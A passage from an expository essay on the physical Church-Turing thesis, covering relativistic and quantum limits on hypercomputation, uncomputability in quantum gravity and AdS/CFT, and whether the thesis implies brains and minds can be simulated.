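Etesi and Németi leave the objection about memory unanswered. A program that runs for ever on a fixed length of tape eventually repeats an earlier configuration, which an ordinary computer can detect, but other programs need ever more tape. Etesi and Németi set such limits aside because they ask only what general relativity permits, and they could point out that a Turing machine's tape is unlimited too. But a Turing machine that gives an answer has used only a finite length of tape, whereas the observer's answer "never halts" may depend on a run that has filled an infinite one. By the Bekenstein bound, infinite memory needs infinite space or energy. The orbiting computer is therefore not a finite system in the sense of the physical thesis, so the machine wouldn't refute the thesis even if it worked.

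### A quantum limit on the speed-up

General relativity leaves out quantum effects. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, estimate how much more time can pass for a computer than for an observer once those effects are included. They define the speed-up α as the computer's elapsed time divided by the observer's.

In flat space, without gravity, a coasting clock measures more time between two events than any other clock. The computer should therefore coast while the observer accelerates. Seen from the computer, the observer rushes away, slows down, turns round and comes back, like a ball thrown upwards. In units where the speed of light, ħ and Boltzmann's constant k are all 1, the calculation runs as follows:

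1. Suppose that the observer accelerates at a constant rate a, starting at time 0 and position 1/a. After a time τ on the observer's own clock, the observer is at time t = sinh(aτ)/a and position x = cosh(aτ)/a.
2. A computer that coasts between the same two events measures √(t² − (x − 1/a)²). This simplifies to (2/a) sinh(aτ/2).
3. Dividing by τ gives α = sinh(aτ/2)/(aτ/2).
4. According to the Unruh effect, a prediction of quantum field theory, an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, with temperature T = a/2π. So aτ/2 equals πTτ, and

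α = sinh(πTτ)/(πTτ).

For positive y, sinh(y)/y is always less than eʸ. An observer who can survive a temperature of at most T for a time τ therefore has

ln α ≤ πTτ.

In ordinary units the right-hand side is πkTτ/ħ. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 1.2 × 10¹⁴ for each second of τ, so the maximum speed-up grows by a factor of e roughly every 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. In a trillionth of a second on the observer's clock, the computer could run for about 5 × 10³¹ years. The observer would need an acceleration of 7 × 10²² metres per second squared. For each kilogram of the observer's mass, the journey would take about as much energy as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe contains.

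The speed-up is enormous but finite, so a Turing machine could do the same work by running longer. Some programs halt only after the observer has returned, so the observer still cannot solve the halting problem. This would be true in flat space even without the Unruh effect, because no path between two events there takes infinitely long. Quantum effects matter more for the halting problem in curved spacetimes where classical theory allows the computer infinite time.

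Borsten and Kim go through several other schemes. In the table, E is the highest energy that the traveller at risk can withstand.

| Scheme | What limits it | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Observer circles the computer at radius R with acceleration a | Radiation like the Unruh effect | √(1 + aR), however long the trip |
| Observer coasts round a universe that closes on itself | The vacuum's own energy, which a fast observer meets as a stream of momentum | Proportional to √E |
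| Observer accelerates in an expanding universe of radius L | Unruh radiation | About 2πTL on long trips |
| Computer accelerates outwards for ever in anti-de Sitter space | Rare high-energy particles | ln α of about 4Eτ |
| Computer orbits a rotating black hole | Heat from the hole and its surroundings | Finite, with no fixed rate |

Anti-de Sitter space is a solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant, meaning that empty space has negative energy. Light can travel to its infinitely distant edge and back in a finite time on a stationary clock. If the space's characteristic length were one light-year, an observer near the centre would wait about three years for the result of an infinite computation done by a computer accelerating toward the edge. But the computer would be exposed to a constant temperature. Although dangerous particles may be extremely rare at that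 temperature, the computer is certain to meet one over infinite time. Its expected lifetime is about e^(E/T), where E is the energy of such a particle and T is the temperature, so the speed-up is finite.

The black hole is a harder case. To last for ever, it must be surrounded by radiation at its own temperature, which eventually destroys the computer in the same way. The hole of ten million solar masses has a temperature of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ kelvin. If the computer can withstand visible light, E/T is again finite, at around 5 × 10¹⁸. But an observer who dives faster reaches the inner horizon sooner, and can exceed any fixed rate on a single plunge. Borsten and Kim argue that their limit still holds as a long-run average, because nobody can cross the inner horizon and repeat the plunge. They rely on Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz's "no-transmission principle", an unproved proposal about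 quantum gravity. They also use unproved conjectures to rule out black holes that never evaporate.

The flat-space limit rests on well-established theory, although nobody has measured the Unruh effect directly. The anti-de Sitter result is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the black-hole result depends on conjectures. Borsten and Kim also assume that the observer and the computer are large physical bodies that known kinds of theory describe well. They exclude an observer made purely of information, who could be scanned, sent to a mirror as light and rebuilt later. That observer would experience no time during the trip, so α would be infinite. In flat space, though, the computer would still run for only a finite time before the light came back, so this would not solve the halting problem.

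### Sums over four-dimensional shapes

A theory of quantum gravity might also make predictions that no program can calculate. There is no agreed theory yet, but Geroch and Hartle's *Computability and Physical Theories* (1986) identified a possible source of such predictions in one approach.

Geroch and Hartle call a number measurable if a technician, starting from raw materials and following finite instructions, can measure it to any accuracy. The instructions can't rely on specially prepared objects, so a rod whose length encodes the halting problem doesn't count. They argued that every measurable number that familiar theories predict is computable.

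The approach they examined treats quantum gravity as a sum over histories. Just as a quantum particle's amplitude is a sum over its possible paths, the average of a quantity A is a weighted sum over all possible four-dimensional spacetimes:

⟨A⟩ = (sum of A e^(−I)) / (sum of e^(−I)).

The number I measures how strongly each spacetime curves. The sums include spacetimes of every size, curvature and topology. Topology is the overall shape that stretching can't change. A sphere and a doughnut, for example, have different topologies.

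To calculate the sums, one can build spacetimes from n corner points, joined into four-dimensional relatives of the triangle:

1. List every way to join the n points.
2. Discard those that don't form a proper four-dimensional space.
3. Where several constructions have the same topology, keep only one.
4. For each that remains, add up the contributions from all possible edge lengths.
5. Repeat for larger and larger n and take the limit.

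Step 3 is the difficulty. For closed surfaces with an inside and an outside, a program can compare topologies by calculating corners minus edges plus faces, which gives 2 for any sphere and 0 for any doughnut. Andrey Markov proved that no program can always tell whether two four-dimensional shapes have the same topology. *The world problem* (2005) outlines a proof that turns a Turing machine and its input into a four-dimensional shape. This shape has the same topology as a second shape if and only if the machine halts, so a program that could always compare the two would solve the halting problem.

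This doesn't make the result for any one n uncomputable, since some program contains the correct finite list of duplicates. There may, however, be no single program that works for every n. The limit could then be uncomputable, like the limit of Specker's sequence, but it needn't be.

Geroch and Hartle stressed that the argument is tentative. The limit may not exist, and ⟨A⟩ may not be measurable. Physicists could also avoid the undecidable step by dropping step 3 and counting every construction, or by including only one topology. These choices define different theories, and no experimental evidence yet favours one over the others.

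They also thought an uncomputable theory would be inconvenient but not disastrous. Physicists could still predict a result to within 10 per cent, then 1 per cent, but each improvement might need a new idea. *Dominant Topologies in Euclidean Quantum Gravity* (1997) summarises their view as allowing approximations to any desired accuracy. That is right only if mathematicians keep having new ideas, because if one program could supply all the approximations, the number would be computable. The consequences for the physical thesis would be more serious. If such a theory were true and ⟨A⟩ were measurable, the technician's apparatus would be a physical system whose results no Turing machine could predict to every accuracy.

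In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson called the idea a speculation and saw no theoretical or empirical reason to expect physics to solve uncomputable problems. That seems fair. The argument shows that the computability of present theories doesn't guarantee that a future theory will be computable, but it identifies no uncomputable prediction.

### If gravity is not quantum

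Other arguments about gravity concern the speed of computation. One starts from semiclassical gravity, in which matter obeys quantum theory but the gravitational field doesn't. The field depends on the average distribution of the matter, so a particle with equal amplitudes for being in two places attracts other objects as if half its mass were in each.

This field also acts on the particle, so the equation for its amplitudes depends on the amplitudes themselves, which makes the Schrödinger equation nonlinear. Abrams and Lloyd had shown that nonlinearity can let a quantum computer solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Ordinary quantum theory keeps nearly identical states nearly identical, but a nonlinear law can push them apart exponentially fast. A computer could then prepare a qubit whose state depends very slightly on whether a problem has a solution, and let the nonlinear evolution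 magnify the difference until a measurement can detect it.

Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026), in *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*, show that a slow, heavy qubit in a weak semiclassical field could in principle solve these problems efficiently. They regard the result as evidence that gravity is quantum. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) objects that the computing power a theory allows is no reason to reject it, and that physicists should find out by experiment how much computing power the universe has. It adds that the conclusion depends on extra assumptions about how measurement affects the field. The objection is reasonable, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard. Either way, the result bears only on the versions of the thesis that concern speed.

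### Growing wormholes

The best-studied models of quantum gravity come from the AdS/CFT correspondence, which Juan Maldacena proposed in 1997. According to this conjecture, which has much evidence behind it, a theory of gravity inside anti-de Sitter space is equivalent to a quantum field theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. A "dictionary" translates states and measurements between the two theories. Our universe is not an anti-de Sitter space, since its accelerating expansion suggests a positive cosmological constant.

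The AdS/CFT correspondence is encouraging for the physical thesis. If a Turing machine can simulate the boundary theory and compute the dictionary that translates between the boundary and the interior, it can simulate gravity in the interior, though perhaps slowly. The quantum extended thesis also requires the simulation to be efficient, and this requirement leads to a puzzle about wormholes in the correspondence.

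Some black holes in these models have two exteriors connected by a wormhole. According to general relativity, the wormhole keeps growing for a very long time, but everything that is easy to measure on the boundary settles down quickly. If describing the black hole's state takes n qubits, the settling takes a time of roughly n log n and the growth lasts for a time of about 2ⁿ. Leonard Susskind proposed that the wormhole's volume corresponds to the complexity of the boundary state, which is the smallest number of gates that can prepare it from a simple starting state.

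Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani (2019), in *Computational pseudorandomness, the wormhole growth paradox, and constraints on the AdS/CFT duality*, argued that any solution to the puzzle has a price. Their argument has four steps:

1. Let the boundary state evolve, and at intervals apply one of four operations to a qubit, chosen at random. One of the four does nothing. Each of these small "shocks" barely affects the wormhole's size.
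2. Someone who knows the list of shocks can run the evolution backwards and find out how long it lasted. Without the list, the possibilities multiply. For 50 shocks there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, and searching them takes a quantum computer about 10¹⁵ tries. So a state that has evolved for a time n² should look the same as one that has evolved for n³.
3. Inside, the two wormholes differ in length by a factor of n. Observers spread along the wormhole could each try to signal to the next before hitting the singularity, and the number of successes would give a rough length.
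4. These observers can't all meet to compare notes, but a quantum computer that simulated the inside could combine their results.

If the dictionary were easy to compute and a quantum computer could efficiently simulate gravity, the computer could translate the boundary state, simulate the observers and tell the two states apart. This is infeasible by step 2, so either the dictionary takes exponential time to compute, or the quantum extended thesis fails for quantum gravity.

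The first alternative is less dramatic, because a dictionary is a translation between two descriptions and no physical process has to carry it out. Bouland and colleagues caution, however, that someone with access to both sides might exploit a complex dictionary to compute more than a quantum computer can. They also acknowledge that they proved the search bound only for a simplified model in which the hole's evolution randomly shuffles strings of bits, and that the claim about real boundary states is a conjecture. Measuring the energy of many copies of a state would reveal something about the shocks, but they argue, without proof, that this takes more copies than estimating the volume does.

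### Alice and the horizon

An observer who jumps into the hole could sidestep the dictionary altogether. Susskind (2020), in *Horizons Protect Church-Turing*, considers a two-sided hole that Bob disturbed from one side in the past, sending in a shock wave. On the other side, Alice wants to know whether the state's complexity is rising or falling. If the wave entered at a time t_w before the present moment 0, and the hole takes a time t* to scramble a disturbance, the wormhole's volume V changes at the rate

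dV/dt = ½ tanh((t − Δ)/2), where Δ = t_w − t*.

With t_w = 30 and t* = 10, in units of the space's characteristic length, the volume shrinks until t = 20 and grows after that. Its rate of change is −0.38 at t = 18 and +0.38 at t = 22. By t = 30 the rate has almost reached its normal value of 0.5.

An observer outside the black hole should need exponential time to decide whether its interior is growing or shrinking. If Alice jumps in between t = 20 and t = 30, she meets the shock wave just behind the horizon and learns almost at once that the growth is abnormal. Before t = 20, the wave is so energetic that she would hit a wall of radiation at the horizon, and after t = 30 she notices nothing.

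Aaronson first took this as a sign that some assumption was wrong. Susskind considered that possibility but instead restricted the quantum extended thesis to systems that can still communicate with the boundary of space. Alice can't send her answer out, so she doesn't violate the restricted version. Physicists know of teleportation schemes that could extract some information from a wormhole, but the restricted thesis predicts that none of them can extract Alice's answer efficiently.

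The restriction fits the way people use the thesis, though adding it after finding a counterexample may look like an attempt to save the thesis. Someone who wants a problem solved needs the answer where they are. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) similarly suggests that the thesis should apply only to observers who separate, meet again and compare how quickly they computed. As with Alice's jump, the observer in Etesi and Németi's relativistic machine who learns whether the program halts can never return to tell the computer's owner.

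It is less clear that the horizon provides this protection. *Holographic pseudoentanglement and the complexity of the AdS/CFT dictionary* (Akers, Bouland and colleagues, 2024) considers any two geometries, with or without horizons. It constructs families of boundary states that approximately match them but that no efficient quantum computation can tell apart, given a standard cryptographic assumption. The paper compares this to homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. Someone with the boundary state might similarly be able to act on the space inside without finding out its shape.

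These states come from simplified models and lack some properties of real boundary states. If real ones behaved the same way, an observer in a space with no horizon could measure its shape and report back, which would violate even Susskind's restricted thesis unless something else prevented it. Quantum mechanics may prevent this. *Learning with errors may remain hard against quantum holographic attacks* (2025) concludes that measuring lengths inside anti-de Sitter space probably can't violate the quantum extended thesis, because precise measurements run into quantum limits and disturb the geometry being measured.

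## What the thesis implies about the brain

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so it is a finite physical system. If a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system, it can simulate a brain, and a program could do whatever a brain does, including proving theorems and holding conversations. David Deutsch made this argument in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) reprinted. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, a program with the full range of human mental abilities, "must be possible" because a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in arbitrarily fine detail, "provided it is given enough time and memory".

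Deutsch presented this as a consequence of known physics. According to the forum post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that he had proved it in the 1980s. That overstates his 1985 paper. Nobody has since derived the thesis for the whole Standard Model or for gravity, but a brain involves only a small part of physics.

### The physics a brain needs

The processes in a neuron consist of atomic nuclei and electrons moving under electric and magnetic forces. At the brain's energies, nuclei behave as heavy charged particles. A molecule at body temperature has a thermal energy of about 0.03 electronvolts, and breaking a chemical bond takes a few electronvolts, while the Large Hadron Collider reaches 10¹³ electronvolts. Gravity is a steady downward pull. The weak force appears almost only as radioactive decay, mostly of potassium, perhaps a hundred times a second in the whole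 brain, and a program can sample those decays from the measured half-life.

The unsolved problems of the Standard Model therefore matter little for the brain. Baez proved in 1983 that the quantum evolution of any number of electrically charged particles is computable, which covers the main force at work there. The theorem leaves out magnetic effects and light, which are small corrections for the low-mass atoms that make up most of a brain. A complete proof would have to bound these corrections, but the case that a Turing machine can simulate a brain is much stronger than the case for particle collisions.

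A brain also takes in blood, heat and signals from the senses. The simulator can receive these as data, or simulate the body and the room as well. Because a brain is warm and noisy, a simulation must produce each outcome with the right probability. Even a perfect simulation of a woman's brain might only produce a remark she could equally well have made, rather than predict her next one.

### Penrose's conjecture

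The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejects the other premise, that every physical process is computable. He conjectured that mathematicians have insights no algorithm can reach, and that some physical process in their brains must therefore be uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir note that the physical thesis is false if he is right, but they call his conjecture highly controversial.

Penrose's argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as the philosopher John Lucas's had in 1961. Penrose put the theorem in terms of programs, using the same kind of self-reference as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose that a program A, given a program q and an input n, halts only if q runs for ever on n. Let k be the program that takes a number n and runs A on program n with input n.

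If A halted when given k and k's own number, k would halt too, and A would be wrong. So k runs forever on its own number. A can't confirm this by halting, but anyone who knows that A makes no mistakes can prove it.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't rely on any algorithm that they can know to be sound, meaning free of false results. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this, but he points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that mathematicians may be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. A program that captured a mathematician's reasoning might simulate a whole brain, with no list of axioms to inspect.

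Penrose (1996) found this far-fetched, because an algorithm for advanced mathematics would have given our ancestors no advantage. He thought natural selection was more likely to have favoured a general capacity for understanding. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that this capacity is uncomputable.

Penrose put more weight on a second argument. Suppose a mathematician assumes that a system F captures all her reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so she infers that F is sound, and that F is still sound with the statement "F captures my reasoning" added. She can then see that the enlarged system's Gödel statement is true, although that system can't prove it. But if F captured all her reasoning, the enlarged system could prove everything she can see to be true on this assumption, so F can't capture all her reasoning.

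Chalmers, drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, replied that the contradiction comes from her certainty about herself. Take any reasoner who can do arithmetic, reflect on its own beliefs and be certain that it is consistent:

1. A standard construction gives a sentence G that is true exactly if the reasoner does not believe G.
2. The reasoner works out that if it believed G, it would believe both that it believes G and that it doesn't, and so would be inconsistent.
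3. It is certain that it is consistent, so it concludes that it doesn't believe G.
4. G is therefore true, so the reasoner now believes G and is inconsistent.

None of these steps depends on the reasoner being a computer, so they would apply equally to a reasoner whose brain was a hypercomputer.

Penrose answered that a reasoner avoids the trap by asserting only statements of the form "this program never halts". A hypercomputer that judged all such statements correctly could safely trust itself, because its G would not have that form. This is true, but it doesn't show that people are entitled to the same certainty. Mathematicians trust their methods partly because those methods have worked, and they still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives as a core objection that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.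 Penrose argued that errors can be corrected, but correcting the known ones doesn't guarantee that the method is free of others.

The argument also applies, as Penrose acknowledged, to machines with a built-in solution to the halting problem, to machines that solve the halting problem for those machines, and so on. The physics in the brain would therefore have to surpass all of them. Even the logician Solomon Feferman, who found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, wrote in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that the argument did nothing to strengthen his view.

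### Gravity in the neurons

Penrose looked for the missing physics in gravity. Two arrangements of mass curve spacetime differently, and he proposed that a superposition of them is unstable and collapses to one of them after a time of about ħ/E, where E measures the gravitational difference between the arrangements. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells, and that the selection of the outcome is uncomputable.

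Similar theories in which gravity collapses superpositions make the selection random, and a program with coin flips could simulate that. So experiments could confirm that gravity causes collapse without refuting the thesis. Penrose needs the selection to be uncomputable in a way that goes beyond chance, and he called his reasons for expecting this "far from conclusive".

The superposition would also have to survive in the brain until the selection is complete. For a selection that takes a fortieth of a second, E is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the thermal energy of a single molecule in the brain. Penrose conceded that there was a fundamental problem in seeing how the quantum state could last inside microtubules and spread from one neuron to the next.

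He also doubted in 1996 that a computer-controlled robot could ever hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation, which chatbots now do. AI systems have proved open conjectures as well, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. These advances don't refute his argument, which is about everything people could prove in principle, but they make it seem less likely that mathematical talent needs an uncomputable ingredient.

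### How long a simulation would take

If both premises hold, a program that simulates a brain exists. The premises don't guarantee that the program could run in usable time, that anyone could obtain the data to start it, or that the simulation would have a mind.

The thesis doesn't limit how long a simulation can take, and simulating a brain particle by particle looks hopeless. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles. Even if each had only two states and interacted only with its neighbours, simulating one second of brain activity with the simple method for quantum computers would take about 10⁸⁴ gates, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Better methods need far fewer gates, but still too many to run.

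A coarser simulation, of neurons and the connections between them, might be enough. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. If each connection needs updating about once a second, the simulation needs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸. Nobody knows whether such a simulation would leave out something essential. Deutsch doubts that the brain's special abilities come from quantum computing, and he says most researchers in quantum computation doubt it too, which favours the coarser estimate.

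### The starting data

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They say Deutsch's principle gives no reason to think otherwise, because it is an unproved conjecture, because nobody can obtain the Hamiltonian and starting state of 10²⁶ particles, and because an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events in an open world. They don't claim that the brain's behaviour is uncomputable once its laws and starting state are known.

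The principle is unproved, but the argument about brains depends only on its low-energy part. Physicists can also write down the Hamiltonian for electrons and nuclei from the number and type of the particles.

Copying a particular person exactly is probably impossible, because nobody can measure the starting state of 10²⁶ particles, and quantum theory doesn't allow anyone to read an unknown state without disturbing it. But intelligence can't depend on the exact state of every particle, since sleep and coffee change that state and people stay intelligent.

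Creating an intelligent program would also allow more freedom than copying a particular person. The human genome fits into about 800 megabytes, and Deutsch argued that the information that distinguishes human thinking from ape thinking must lie in a small part of it. A simulation could in principle start from a fertilised egg, but it would have to include years of growth and an environment for the child to grow up in.

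The third reason relies on non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens in one case over time. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average gain is 5 per cent a round, so players who start with $100 have an average of about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player, who wins half the rounds, has about 50 cents left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic in a more complex way, so past data are no guide to the future.

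Non-ergodicity may make a process hard to forecast, but it doesn't make it hard to simulate. A few lines of code can simulate this gamble. An intelligent being doesn't have to forecast the world either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that human brains respond sensibly to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and an accurate simulation of a brain would respond in the same way.

Their paper also predicts that machines will fail on material that is not in their training data. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was not in any training data, because nobody had found it.

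### Whether a simulated mind is a mind

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer can simulate the brain. His paper *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* cites Church's thesis as the reason, but the 1936 thesis is about what a human clerk can compute, and only the physical thesis would support him. Searle denied that running the right program is enough for a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person's answers might satisfy a Chinese speaker, but the person understands none of them.

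*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) summarises two common replies. One is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and notes. The other is that symbols acquire meaning when the system can perceive the world and act in it.

The dispute doesn't matter much for intelligence in the sense of ability. Unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet, a simulated calculator gives real sums, and a proof found by a simulated mathematician would be a real proof. Consciousness is different, because a system could imitate its outward signs without having it.

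Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. In a well-known argument for this view, a brain's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person behaves the same at every step, and the conclusion is that the final silicon brain must be conscious too. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents this argument in order to oppose it. The weak point is the assumption that each replacement leaves experience unchanged, because identical behaviour doesn't prove that, and small losses could add up. But an opponent has to accept that a person's experience could fade while they sincerely reported that nothing had changed.

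Even if functionalism is true, the physical thesis doesn't guarantee that a simulated brain would be conscious, because it requires only that the program's results be accurate. A giant table listing a person's response to every possible situation would give the right results with almost none of the brain's internal organisation. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) therefore argue that a simulation shares a brain's conscious properties if those properties depend on internal causal organisation and the computer physically has the same organisation. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, reply that an ordinary computer can imitate a system perfectly and still lack that structure.

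*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely current language models are to be capable of consciousness under different assumptions. The results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and depend as much on the favoured theory of consciousness as on the interpretation of the evidence.

### Machine intelligence without the thesis

Machine intelligence could be possible even if the physical thesis is false. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) argues that if a brain can think, it is natural to suppose that a machine can. If Penrose is right that neurons exploit an uncomputable process, engineers might build a device that exploits it too, and that device would be an intelligent machine, though not a Turing machine. If the uncomputable process happened only inside black holes, it would have no bearing on brains. The programs that proved theorems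 in 2026 don't simulate a brain, so their abilities don't depend on whether a brain can be simulated.

Deutsch does use the thesis to argue in the other direction. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), he argues that because all thinking is computation, people can think anything an artificial mind can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. Without the technology, those limits are severe. If a machine needs 10¹⁵ operations to reach an idea, a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 30 million years. Like the person in Searle's room, they might also follow every step correctly without understanding the result.
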